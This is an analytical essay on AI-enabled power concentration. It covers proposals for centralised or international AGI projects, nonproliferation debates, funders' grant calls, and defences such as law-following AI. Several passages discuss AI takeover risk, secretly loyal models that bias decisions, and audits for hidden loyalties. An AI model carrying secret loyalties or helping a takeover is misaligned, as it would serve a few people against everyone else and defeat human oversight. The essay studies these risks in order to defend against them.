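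The strategy has two serious weaknesses. First, AI may favour attack in some areas. For example, it is fairly easy to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone to do something, but much harder to train one to recognise when persuasion has become manipulation. Second, defences take time to build. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin wrote that the best criticism he had received came from AI safety researchers, who thought AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three.

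Buterin proposed holding people legally liable for harm from AI and, if that wasn't enough, preparing a way to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. In one version, industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies all signed an approval every week. The approval would cover every chip at once, so the three bodies couldn't switch off one country's chips and leave another's running. Buterin had therefore accepted a central authority after all, but its only power would be to stop everyone's chips together. That power would be much less useful to a would-be dictator than an AI that can burn other people's GPUs.

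### A government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also feared private power but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *IV. The Project*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps as defence contractors, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted that he had roots in effective altruism and invested in AI.

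Aschenbrenner called his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", but he also described the project as the only sane option. He gave four main reasons:

- **Control.** A chief executive with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the American government. Democracies already keep the most powerful weapons under government command, and don't try to balance that power by letting companies own nuclear arsenals.
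- **Security.** China would make stealing the best models its top intelligence priority, and private companies couldn't protect them without the state's help.
- **Safety.** Competing companies would race through the intelligence explosion, while a single project could use some of its lead to solve safety problems. Ordinary regulation would be too slow.
- **International order.** A coalition of democracies could pool its resources, as Britain and the United States did for the atomic bomb. It could then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves.

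The argument about control is strong against an unsupervised company. But Aschenbrenner relied on checks that have limited governments for centuries, such as generals refusing illegal orders. If superintelligence replaced the generals, as Forethought fears, this check would disappear just when the government gained its most powerful weapon. Aschenbrenner knew the project would need new safeguards. He suggested that the Senate confirm its senior officials, and complained that hardly anyone had worked out how the checks and balances would operate.

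By December 2026 the leading companies were still competing with one another. His prediction could still prove correct, since he allowed until 2028, but he had expected officials in Washington to be seriously discussing such a project by about then.

### One Western project or several?

In December 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this kind of plan in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* They concluded that centralising AGI development in the West was "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They were very uncertain, but thought that no one should be very confident it would be good. William MacAskill was among those who commented on their drafts.

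They agreed that one project would reduce racing between Western companies, but not necessarily by much. Teams inside a project can also race each other, and regulators could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition can even improve safety if companies look for faults in one another's systems or try to appear more responsible.

The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. If the United States combined all its computing power, it might get far enough ahead to pause before building superintelligence. But China might respond by combining its own projects, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy might also slow the American project. And if politicians had created the project to beat China, they might find it hard to slow down even with a large lead.

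On security, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the fuller version of the article, points out that one project would have fewer systems to protect and more money for protecting them, but would also be a much more attractive target. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expected centralisation to protect AI better from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would try harder if there were only one. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) adds that a national project built with existing parts could have Chinese "trojan horses" hidden deep inside its data centres. Merging the companies would not solve that problem, and according to the paper, moving the supply chain to the United States would take years.

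Hadshar and Davidson worried most that a single AI project would concentrate power. No rival would have both the expertise to detect a secret loyalty and a reason to expose it. The project could also keep its best systems to itself without losing customers to a competitor. And it would probably work more closely with the government, since a president can supervise one project much more closely than five. Courts and newspapers would then face the combined power of the project and the government, instead of companies and a government that could resist each other.

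A well-designed project could avoid some of this. For example, a law could limit the project to safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training, and require it to share its models with companies that would adapt and sell them. The law could also forbid it to lobby politicians or buy media companies. Hadshar and Davidson reply that a government can repeal such rules, whereas a company facing real competition has to keep selling good products to survive. They hadn't seen a plan that explained what would stop the project from ignoring its limits once it became extremely powerful.

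This seems right, but having several companies doesn't guarantee competition either. One might pull far ahead in an intelligence explosion, or the government might take control of all of them. Hadshar and Davidson suggested that the leading company could be required to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell rivals a copy of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computation as its best one. These rules depend on a government to enforce them, much as the limits on a single project do.

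They also denied that centralisation is inevitable. Rising costs might leave room for only a few projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the revenue and both profit. A government that wants AI for national security can also hire several contractors, as it does for aircraft.

### How far did the turn go?

These essays show which arguments were available to longtermists, but not how many people changed their minds. Critch didn't think most effective altruists supported forcible pivotal acts even in 2022, and he was relieved that the leading companies didn't seem to support them either.

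Some longtermists still see a place for a joint AGI project between governments. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill (2026) tentatively considered such a project feasible and desirable, and included a draft treaty in plain English. He called the note work in progress and didn't plan to continue this line of research. It is part of Forethought's series on international AGI projects, so the organisation that did most to publicise AI-enabled coups has also tried to design a centralised project. An international project would probably be harder for one president to capture than an American one, because several governments would have to agree, but it would still leave fewer rivals outside to challenge it.

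The best argument for centralisation is that every additional project adds another chance of disaster. One reader of Hadshar and Davidson's article objected that they had underestimated this risk, comparing each new AGI to another ball drawn from Bostrom's urn. Another reader expected centralisation to slow AI development enormously, which people who fear an AI takeover might welcome.

A made-up example shows how much the total chance of a disaster or a dictatorship depends on the risk of disaster from each project. Suppose that, if no project causes a disaster, the chance of a dictatorship is 10% with one project and 2% with three, and that the projects' chances of causing a disaster are independent. The table gives the total chance.

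| Chance that each project causes a disaster | One project | Three projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | 8% |
| 5% | 15% | 16% |
| 10% | 19% | 29% |

Three projects are safer than one if each has less than about a 4% chance of causing a disaster, and above that one project is safer. The risks of real projects aren't independent. If all three used the same flawed alignment method, they would tend to fail together, so the second and third would add less risk than the table implies. But a race between them could make each more dangerous than a single project would be.

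Hadshar and Davidson put the overall risk from misalignment below 10%, which they said was lower than many people's estimates, and admitted that they hadn't modelled this trade-off. Their conclusion could therefore be reasonable for them but wrong for someone who thinks alignment is much harder. If each project had a 95% chance of causing a disaster, the number of projects would hardly matter, which helps explain why Yudkowsky now wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. To enforce such a ban everywhere, governments would need much of the global coordination that Bostrom hoped a singleton would provide.

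## Do AI safety policies themselves concentrate power?

A worldwide ban on superintelligence would require governments to have power over everyone who might build it. Milder safety policies also give some people power over others, because whoever keeps dangerous AI away from most people decides who may have it. A policy meant to prevent an AI takeover or a terrorist attack could therefore help a few people dominate the rest.

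### The case against nonproliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this criticism in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits who can get powerful AI, such as licences for developers, export controls on chips, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

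Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the right defence depends on which danger is real. If superintelligence might escape control, it helps to have only a few AI projects and a government that monitors them. But if AI is a normal technology that spreads slowly, as electricity did, the main danger is that people will use it for their own ends, for example to undermine democracy. Concentrating AI in a few hands then makes the danger worse. They therefore doubt that a compromise between the two views would work.

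Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, so that attacks and accidents do less damage. For example, hospitals could find and fix flaws in their software, and companies that make DNA to order could check what customers are ordering. Many such measures help whichever view is right. A few, such as encouraging open-weight models, help only if AI is a normal technology, and they admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control.

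In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) chart the debate by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the things that slow its effects, such as regulation and habit. Many AI executives fall in the same quadrant as some of the industry's fiercest critics, because both groups expect superintelligence to overcome those obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues take both the technology and the obstacles seriously. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to prepare for that.

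This is a good argument about attacks that people can defend against. A commenter on 80,000 Hours' profile doubted that there would be a defence against every weapon a superintelligence could design cheaply, and pointed out that nobody can take back a model after its release. On this view, a few groups will have to control the most powerful systems, and what matters is that many people have a say in what those groups do, perhaps through votes in a legislature. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a bioweapon also requires materials and equipment, which governments can restrict without restricting AI. The commenter thought that policing every laboratory might take even more power than policing AI. We don't know who is right, because it depends on weapons nobody has invented.

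### Licensing developers

A licensing system gives officials power over AI companies. It also gives established companies an advantage over newcomers that can't afford the tests and lawyers.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan worry mainly about government officials. They are most suspicious of interventions that act on predicted harm, restrict people who aren't responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking. They expect a government that relies on restrictions to keep demanding more restrictions, because rivals can match the best models within months. They see an early sign of this in the US government's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

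They also recall that the government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. The courts and the executive later removed the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking. This example is partly reassuring, since a democracy corrected its mistake. But a government might be harder to correct if it used licences to favour an AI company it had come to depend on.

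A Senate draft bill from September 2026 would let Washington block the release of unsafe AI models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). States would then have less power to act if Washington misused its authority or did nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer several regulators, ideally competing with one another. That would make it harder for one politician to control AI, although companies might look for the most lenient regulator.

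Transparency laws avoid much of this problem because they tell the public more about powerful companies without requiring any official to decide who may build AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers them the right place to start. He cites California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), written jointly by forecasters who expect very rapid AI progress and researchers who do not, also endorses transparency, along with independent audits.

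But a company can be fully open about a dangerous model and still release it. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that Amodei expects powerful AI within one or two years, which leaves little time to gather evidence and then pass stronger laws. Congress has not moved quickly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. One of them would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits.

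### Restricting access to strong models

A company can also decide for itself to offer its strongest model only to selected users. In Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic lets chosen organisations use a powerful model to find flaws in software before attackers do. Restricting access in this way gives the company power over everyone who wants the model and the chosen organisations an advantage over those left out.

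Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricted access can help for a short time, but they worry about schools, hospitals and small government agencies, which often have poor defences. If anyone could download an equally good model six months later, a bank with early access would have had a six-month head start on fixing its software over a hospital without it.

Restricted access also makes it easier for a few people to gain the exclusive access that worries Forethought. The usual reply is that companies should share dangerous models with several trusted groups, such as legislators, courts and independent auditors. These groups could then check what an executive's AI can do and get equally good advice themselves. This protects people much better if the law decides who gets access, because a chief executive with that power can remove a critic's access just when the critic needs the model most.

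### Limits on open weights

Limits on open-weight models would give the companies that sell access to closed models more power over everyone who depends on them, including small firms, foreign governments and researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if only a few companies can develop the best models, only their staff will have the deep access that safety research requires. A flaw in one popular model could also affect every product built on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

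The main argument for limiting open models is that people can remove their safeguards by training them further. A terrorist could then use a model without the developer knowing.

Some people who worry about concentrated power also doubt that open models would do much to prevent it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, argued in its 2024 call for proposals, *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, that technology companies had become extremely powerful even though most of their products had open-source alternatives. It thought the benefits of openness often went to whoever had the most resources. This seems right, since a company that can run a million copies of a model has far more power than a university that can run ten copies of the same model.

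Open weights are more useful against narrower dangers. A company can't cut off a customer who already has a copy, and outsiders can examine the model for secret loyalties. The institute has also funded work on safeguards that are hard to remove. If these work, companies could release more models without helping terrorists as much, though the work is still at the research stage.

### Enforcing a halt

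A halt to superintelligence development would shift power from the leading AI companies to the governments enforcing the halt. Inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips were and what people were using them for. As algorithms improved, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller data centres, so enforcement would probably become more intrusive.

Supporters of a halt reply that it is the best protection against the people who would own superintelligence, because they couldn't use it to seize the world if it were never built. The commenter who raised a ban under 80,000 Hours' profile called it a favourite solution, but "really a stopgap". One reply to Hadshar's worry about weaker AI was that the worry might make little difference in practice, because weaker AI could start an intelligence explosion, so a ban on superintelligence would have to cover weaker AI too.

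The power to close a data centre is much less dangerous than the power to command an army of robots. But the power to enforce a ban becomes more dangerous if the ban exempts military or government projects, because the enforcers could then build superintelligence while everyone else had to stop. A halt therefore protects people from its enforcers only if it applies to them too. Buterin's plan would help here, since it couldn't stop one country's industrial AI chips without stopping every other country's.

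Rival states could also enforce a halt without a central authority, by threatening to sabotage any project that seemed close to dominance. But a mistaken cyberattack or a strike on a data centre could start a war.

### Who decides what counts as a risk?

Some critics of concentrated power would welcome a halt to dangerous technologies. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, complained that researchers who study existential risk rarely consider this option. They cited the 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification as evidence that countries can agree to stop. The precedent is encouraging but not very close, since the expected profits from AI are far larger.

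Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at two of the field's main research centres, in Oxford and Cambridge, objected that a small, wealthy and unrepresentative group was defining dangers for all of humanity. They argued that the field's most influential approach combined longtermism with two other unusual views: that we should maximise total wellbeing, and that it would be good for people to become something more than human. Under that approach's original definition of existential risk, a billion peaceful years without much new technology would count as a catastrophe, and they doubted that most people would agree.

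Cremer and Kemp also thought governments could use fear of extinction to justify almost any emergency power. "Stomp Reflex" was their name for governments' habit of using a crisis to strengthen their own authority. The threat of nuclear war, for example, led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack, and to keep an enormous amount of military information secret. They were particularly worried by Bostrom's thought experiment about universal surveillance, because he published it in a policy journal with a list of policy implications, which they thought an aspiring autocrat could use.

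Cremer and Kemp wanted to bring people with different values into the field and put its proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens. This would make it harder for a few experts to impose a dangerous policy, but democratic approval is not enough by itself. Their own examples of emergency powers include the Patriot Act, which an elected Congress passed 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An assembly with time to hear both sides might have been more careful, though an intelligence explosion might not leave much time.

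In a later version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) added that the dominant approach suits elites who are helping to cause existential risk. Other researchers had long seen AI mainly as a source of corporate power. The AI Now Institute (2025), for example, has for years criticised the control that a few technology companies have over data, computing power and the public debate about AI. People who start from this concern can worry about concentrated power without expecting a future coup. They may also suspect that safety rules will protect the companies that help to write them.

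### The movement's own money

Longtermists who warn about concentrated power depend on a few very rich people for funding. Cremer and Kemp found that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy, which the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz founded, had given $196 million to work on potential risks from AI. Elon Musk, Vitalik Buterin and Jaan Tallinn were among the field's other large donors.

This dependence can discourage criticism even if no donor asks for silence. Cremer and Kemp said that some senior researchers tried to stop them from publishing for fear of offending funders. Cremer and Kemp didn't know whether that fear was justified. MacAskill responded by offering to help fund critical work, but this would have left the critics dependent on the same circle of donors.

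The ties to AI companies are also close. Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic. Karnofsky and Carlsmith, who both used to work at Open Philanthropy, later joined the company, and Karnofsky is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

Anthropic began selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026, which made these ties far more valuable. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. If 1% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive more than five times what Open Philanthropy had given it by the end of 2021. But *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the founders can change their minds and that the value of their gifts depends on the share price. Many employees have become rich too, and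 *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) objects that a number of them are effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement.

Someone whose fortune is in Anthropic shares might gain from licences that kept out competitors, but would probably lose a lot from a halt. This is a reason to examine the movement's arguments for licensing more carefully, but it doesn't show that anyone supports a policy for the money. Tallinn signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, although he had invested in Anthropic.

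The conflict of interest is most serious for people who study power concentration, because the leaders of a successful AI company are among those who might one day seize power. A researcher funded by Anthropic's founders may find it hard to ask whether those founders could seize power. Researchers could reduce the problem by publishing their sources of funding, and donors could help by giving the money to independent trustees who own no AI shares. Donors have a little time to arrange this, since many of Anthropic's employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

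## Who funds this work, and what do they pay for?

Two funders have publicly invited proposals specifically on AI-enabled power concentration. The Future of Life Institute did so in 2024, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes grants, followed in 2026. The institute's call covered a much wider problem than Longview's, and this difference affects what each pays for and how neglected the problem looks.

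### The 2024 call

The Future of Life Institute offered up to $4 million in grants to universities and nonprofits, and expected to give each project between $100,000 and $500,000 for up to three years' work. Its newsletter announcing the call, *New $4 million grants program!*, gave the end of July 2024 as the start of the first review and 15 September as the date of the second. The institute's page for the call gives 31 October instead of 15 September, so it probably extended the deadline.

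The institute counted control over resources, over what people see and hear, and over government as forms of power. It described three bad outcomes. Governments might use surveillance and manipulation to end democracy. AI companies might become monopolies more powerful than elected governments. Superintelligent AI might take over and leave no human in charge. Longtermists usually treat an AI takeover as a separate danger, and many critics of technology companies care mainly about monopoly. The institute treated all three as one problem, in which most people end up with almost no say.

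It suggested topics including AI that the public owns and controls, AI assistants loyal to individual users, and ways to share income if human work loses its value. It discouraged proposals that dismissed the need for safe AI or would transfer power to AI systems. It was also unlikely to fund anyone who thought making AI widely available was enough to make it democratic.

The institute funded 13 projects, including these:

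- **Journalism.** The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* is investigating how AI developers gain influence over politics, information and the military. CalMatters and The Markup are tracking AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions.
- **An index of autocratisation.** Researchers are measuring how AI helps governments become more autocratic, including in mature democracies.
- **Forecasts of lock-in.** Formation Research is estimating the probability of different kinds of lock-in, and building a test of how much an AI system adds to the risk.
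- **Tamper-resistant open models.** The Center for AI Safety is using its grant to write another call for proposals, on safeguards that people can't easily remove from open-weight models.
- **Data infrastructure.** OpenMined is building a system that lets news organisations and other data owners keep their data and receive a payment for each query.
- **Antitrust.** The Institute for Security and Technology and the Institute for Law & AI are working out when American agencies should consider national security in antitrust cases about AI.

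The antitrust project deals with a problem in 80,000 Hours' Apex story, where the president drops a plan to block a merger after warnings that China would overtake the United States. OpenMined's connection is less direct. Its system might give publishers more bargaining power, but it would do little to stop a president who commands an army of robots.

Thirteen grants of the expected size would cost between $1.3 million and $6.5 million, so we can't tell from the number of awards whether the Future of Life Institute kept to its $4 million limit. If it spent exactly that much, the average grant was about $308,000. The institute also funds related work outside the call. Its *2025 Grants* (2025), for example, includes support for "Unmasking AI", which examines the relationship between governments and large technology companies.

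### The 2026 call

Longview's call described three mechanisms, which are close to Forethought's three risk factors:

- **Coalition substitution and institutional capture.** AI replaces the people whose cooperation a would-be ruler used to need.
- **Exclusive access.** The people in charge of AI systems keep the most advanced capabilities for themselves and control how the most important institutions use AI.
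- **Singular loyalties, open or secret.** A secretly loyal model that many governments and companies used could slightly bias millions of decisions in its principal's favour.

Forethought had counted open and secret loyalty as separate risk factors, and treated the loss of human cooperation as the reason all its risk factors matter. Longview listed that loss as its own mechanism, which makes it easier to propose work on questions such as how a ministry should replace staff with AI, even if the AI isn't especially loyal to anyone.

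Longview thought that steps which would be hard to reverse could plausibly happen within five years, by about the middle of 2031. This is a much weaker claim than a forecast that someone will control the world by then, and Longview said it lacked detailed forecasts. Because of this short horizon, it preferred projects that would produce something useful within months, and expected most grants to last between 6 and 18 months. Applicants had to consider what would happen if AI kept improving for the rest of the decade. Longview asked for a proposal of only 300 words, while the Future of Life Institute had allowed eight pages and sent proposals to outside reviewers. A short form lets a funder move quickly, though it probably favours applicants whose work the funder already knows.

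Proposals also had to be "targeted". Longview wanted each one to address a specific way AI could produce extreme concentration, or a defence against it, rather than existing inequality, AI safety or technology policy in general. For example, a study of whether today's drones comply with humanitarian law would be a poor fit, but a study of who should command a future network of autonomous weapons would be a good one. Economic inequality could still qualify if it affected who might gain control. Longview listed falling wages and mass unemployment among its topics because it thought a society that handled them badly would be more likely to end up under a despot.

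The twelve areas cover most of the mechanisms that researchers had described by then. Some, such as detecting secret loyalties and deciding which systems companies should supply to governments, concern AI companies. Others concern the state's use of AI, including for surveillance and weapons. Longview would also pay for basic research, monitoring of companies and governments, training, and conferences.

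One area is in some tension with the rest. Longview wanted allied democracies to build more data centres, so that no single country would have most of the computing power and the group would stay well ahead of authoritarian rivals. This would spread power within the alliance but increase its advantage over everyone else. Tom Davidson thought a coalition like this was the most likely to try to outgrow the rest of the world.

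Typical grants were between $100,000 and $2 million a year. Longview also offered career funding, usually for about three months, to people who wanted to move into the field, such as law professors, former military officers and investigative journalists.

The call closed on 2 July 2026. Longview does not seem to have announced any awards by early December, so we can compare what the two funders asked for but not yet what they funded.

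| | Future of Life Institute, 2024 | Longview Philanthropy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | AI concentrates power in a few organisations or people, or in AI itself | AI lets a small group of people gain durable control over everyone else |
| Eligible work | Research, tools, journalism and policy; universities and nonprofits only | Projects in twelve areas, new organisations and career changes; companies may apply |
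| Excluded or discouraged | Projects that dismiss AI progress or safety, or only strengthen existing checks | Existing inequality and general AI safety; partisan or electoral work |
| Sums | Up to $4 million in total; $100,000–500,000 per grant | No stated total; typically $100,000–2 million a year |

Longview defined the danger more narrowly than the institute but was more flexible about remedies. The institute wanted new ideas about AI, so it discouraged projects that only reinforced existing checks on power. Longview accepted defences that are not specific to AI, since courts and legislatures protect people against many kinds of ruler. Longview would therefore be the better funder for a plan to train the officials who investigate government departments, while a plan to help newspapers bargain with AI companies would suit the institute better.

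The calls differ partly because of when they were issued and partly because the institute has often criticised large companies. Forethought's report and 80,000 Hours' profile both came out between the calls, and Longview's terms are so similar to Forethought's that the report very likely influenced them. The narrower definition clarifies what a project should achieve, but it leaves less room for people who think that ordinary corporate power, or the gradual disempowerment of everyone, is the larger problem.

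### Other funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants to the donor Jaan Tallinn. In 2024 it created separate tracks for freedom and fairness. The fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) defines a free society as one where people can pursue their goals without arbitrary interference from the powerful, and a fair society as one where morally arbitrary facts don't determine people's chances in life when avoidable. The fund thought everyone could benefit from both values, but that in today's politics one looks right-wing and the other left-wing. It therefore had strong supporters of each value assess the applications.

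The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) budgeted $2–4 million each for a freedom track and a fairness track in its 2026 round. The freedom track is for work on how to avoid "concentrations of authority" in governments, companies or elsewhere. The fairness track is for work on AI concentrating wealth and power in a privileged few, and its aims, as reproduced in the grants database Granted AI (2026), include resisting monopolies in AI. Together, the two tracks cover much of what the Future of Life Institute had included in one funding call.

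The track names, however, are a poor guide to where the money goes. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the fund recommended $34.33 million in 2025, including $13.99 million from the freedom track's assessors and $1.8 million from the fairness track's. Assessors could support any application, and the freedom assessors' largest recommendation was about $1.6 million for MIRI, which works mainly to prevent AI takeover. They recommended $689,000 for ACS Research, the group led by Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, but only $6,000 for Forethought. Forethought received $103,000 from the whole round, about 0.3% of the total. Assessors estimate how much good additional money would do, so they may have recommended little because Forethought had enough from other donors, even if they valued its work.

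Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, is concerned with an older version of the problem. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* (2026) lists the misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people among the nonprofit's priorities, and recommends Althaus and Baumann's 2020 paper as further reading. Macroscopic gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, and its past grantees include the Institute for Law & AI. But that sum also covers work on conflict and on the welfare of AI systems, and Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* adds animal welfare to the list. Like Tallinn, Macroscopic invested early in Anthropic, so it shares the conflict of interest of the field's other donors.

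Coefficient Giving, a much larger funder, directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In 2024, under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it published *Request for proposals*, a call on AI governance with six areas, including law, international governance and the policies of AI companies. Power concentration was not one of the six, and the catastrophes the call described were AI takeover, weapons of mass destruction and upheaval from very rapid technological change. A study of AI-enabled coups could have fitted under "strategic analysis and threat modeling", but the applicant would have had to make the connection. *Request for Proposals*, a listing of the call with a January 2026 deadline, describes much the same areas.

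Coefficient Giving also supports Longview. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy General Support (October 2024)* (2024) records a grant of about $15.2 million for Longview's operating costs. The grant was not specifically for work on power concentration, and Longview has other donors. Still, a researcher rejected by both organisations would have few other longtermist funders to ask.

### How neglected is it?

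80,000 Hours counted a few dozen people in this field, with even fewer working on the problem full time. The total depends on who is included. Its list of organisations that had studied the problem, or were interested in it, includes Apollo Research and Redwood Research, which both work mostly on misaligned AI. Someone at either organisation who tests models for hidden goals might also find a secret loyalty. Counting all such people would make the field considerably larger, and closer in size to the roughly 1,000 people 80,000 Hours counts in AI alignment and control.

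As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants for work on AI-enabled power concentration, the institute's $4 million programme, but said that more money was available privately. In 2024, Open Philanthropy estimated that philanthropists spent less than $200 million a year on catastrophic risks from AI. If the true figure was close to $200 million, the programme was worth about 2% of one year's spending, or less than 1% a year when spread over three years.

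The British government's AI Safety Institute awarded £27 million to 60 alignment projects, chosen from more than 800 applications (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). That is roughly nine times the limit on the Future of Life Institute's call. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) found that about 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round, or more than $29 million, went to AI.

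The problem looks much less neglected under a broader definition. Humanity AI, a coalition of mainstream foundations, plans to invest more than $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*. That is about $100 million a year, at least half of what philanthropists spent on catastrophic AI risks in 2024. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes grants to protect democratic institutions and workers' rights and to strengthen journalism. Ford also supports the AI Now Institute directly, and its *General support for research on diagnosing the harms* (2025) records $367,500 for research on unaccountable and concentrated power in the technology industry.

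Some of this money would have fit the Future of Life Institute's call, but much of it would probably fail Longview's test because it goes to problems that already exist. It may still help, since a newspaper that can investigate an AI company today could also expose a plot in 2030, and a strong union is one more group whose cooperation a ruler needs. Longtermists who count only the people and money devoted to extreme concentration will therefore underestimate the obstacles to it, although they may be right that hardly anyone is preparing for AI that could replace the journalists and union members too.

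Longview's grants could also enlarge the field quickly. If each person costs $200,000 a year, a grant of $2 million a year pays for ten people, and five such grants would double a field of 50. Finding 50 more people who can do the work well may be harder. Open Philanthropy had the opposite problem with its broader AI governance call. By October 2024, it had received more strong applications than its staff could investigate, so it raised its standards.

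## What could prevent it, and do the defences work?

In its report on coups, Forethought recommended a long list of defences but admitted that a powerful leader might remove many of them on the way to seizing power. So it matters who could remove each defence, as well as whether it works.

| Defence | What it should prevent | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Obedient AI replacing officials and soldiers who might refuse an illegal order | A government that retrains or replaces the systems, or changes the law |
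| Audits for hidden loyalties | A secretly loyal AI system reaching the army or the government | Executives who deny auditors access |
| Company rules for models and customers | Someone using a model to plan or carry out a coup | The company, or a customer who changes supplier |
| Shared access to the best AI | A few people having far better AI than everyone else | Whoever controls the computers that run it |
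| Several suppliers and commanders for military AI | One person controlling enough force to seize the state | The officials who buy the systems and assign command |
| Whistleblower protection | Secret preparations | Legislators, or executives who replace the potential witnesses with AI |

These defences mainly guard against coups. They would do less to prevent the slower routes to concentrated power, because a company can outgrow its rivals, or a government can stop needing its taxpayers, without anyone giving an illegal order.

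### AI that refuses illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government and other high-stakes jobs should be loyal to their principals only within the law. It calls an agent without this limit an "AI henchman" and argues that the law should keep henchmen out of sensitive government jobs.

Their main reason is that the usual deterrents don't work on AI. An official who breaks the law risks prison or a lawsuit, but an AI agent doesn't. In one of their examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but the relevant civil rights statute applies only to a "person", so if an AI agent ran the prison, the prisoner might have nobody to sue.

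The proposal would also have the robot soldiers in Forethought's scenario follow the law when it conflicts with the head of state's orders.

Older proposals of this kind assumed that programmers would have to translate laws into code, but AI models can now read statutes and court decisions directly. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. These grades are good evidence that models can often work out what the law requires, but weak evidence that they would refuse a powerful principal who told them to break it.

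The law also permits some dangerous things. Forethought points out that giving an AI system a secret loyalty may not be illegal, so a law-following AI researcher might do it on request. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that an action that is harmless when a person does it can be harmful when AI does it at superhuman speed or scale. For example, a police officer who reads one person's public posts does little harm, but an AI system could read everyone's and compile a file on each citizen. If a ruler controls the legislature, law-following AI will enforce whatever the legislature passes.

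### An order that a court might strike down

The hardest orders for such a system look lawful, but a court would probably strike them down. Suppose a president tells an AI system to remove 200,000 names from the voting rolls a week before an election. An old statute arguably allows it, and government lawyers have signed a memo supporting it, but the system estimates an 80% chance that a court would block the order.

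O'Keefe and colleagues consider two ways for the system to decide what the law requires. It could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might act on legal conclusions that almost no lawyer would accept. Or it could predict how a court would rule, which would at least tie its decision to people with the authority to interpret the law. The prediction would have to assume an honest process, ignoring the chance that someone might bribe the judge or hide the evidence.

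The system would still need a threshold for refusing when it is uncertain whether an order is lawful. Suppose that wrongly refusing a lawful order does one unit of harm, because officials can correct the rolls after the election, while wrongly obeying an unlawful one does ten, because the election is hard to repeat. If the order is unlawful with probability p, refusing is better when 10p > 1 − p, or when p is above about 9%. If a court could easily undo the order, the two harms might be equal, and the system should refuse only when p is above 50%. This suggests that law-following AI should be much more cautious about orders that are hard to reverse. But a 9% threshold would also let opponents of an elected government block many lawful policies, since they would need only a fairly plausible legal argument.

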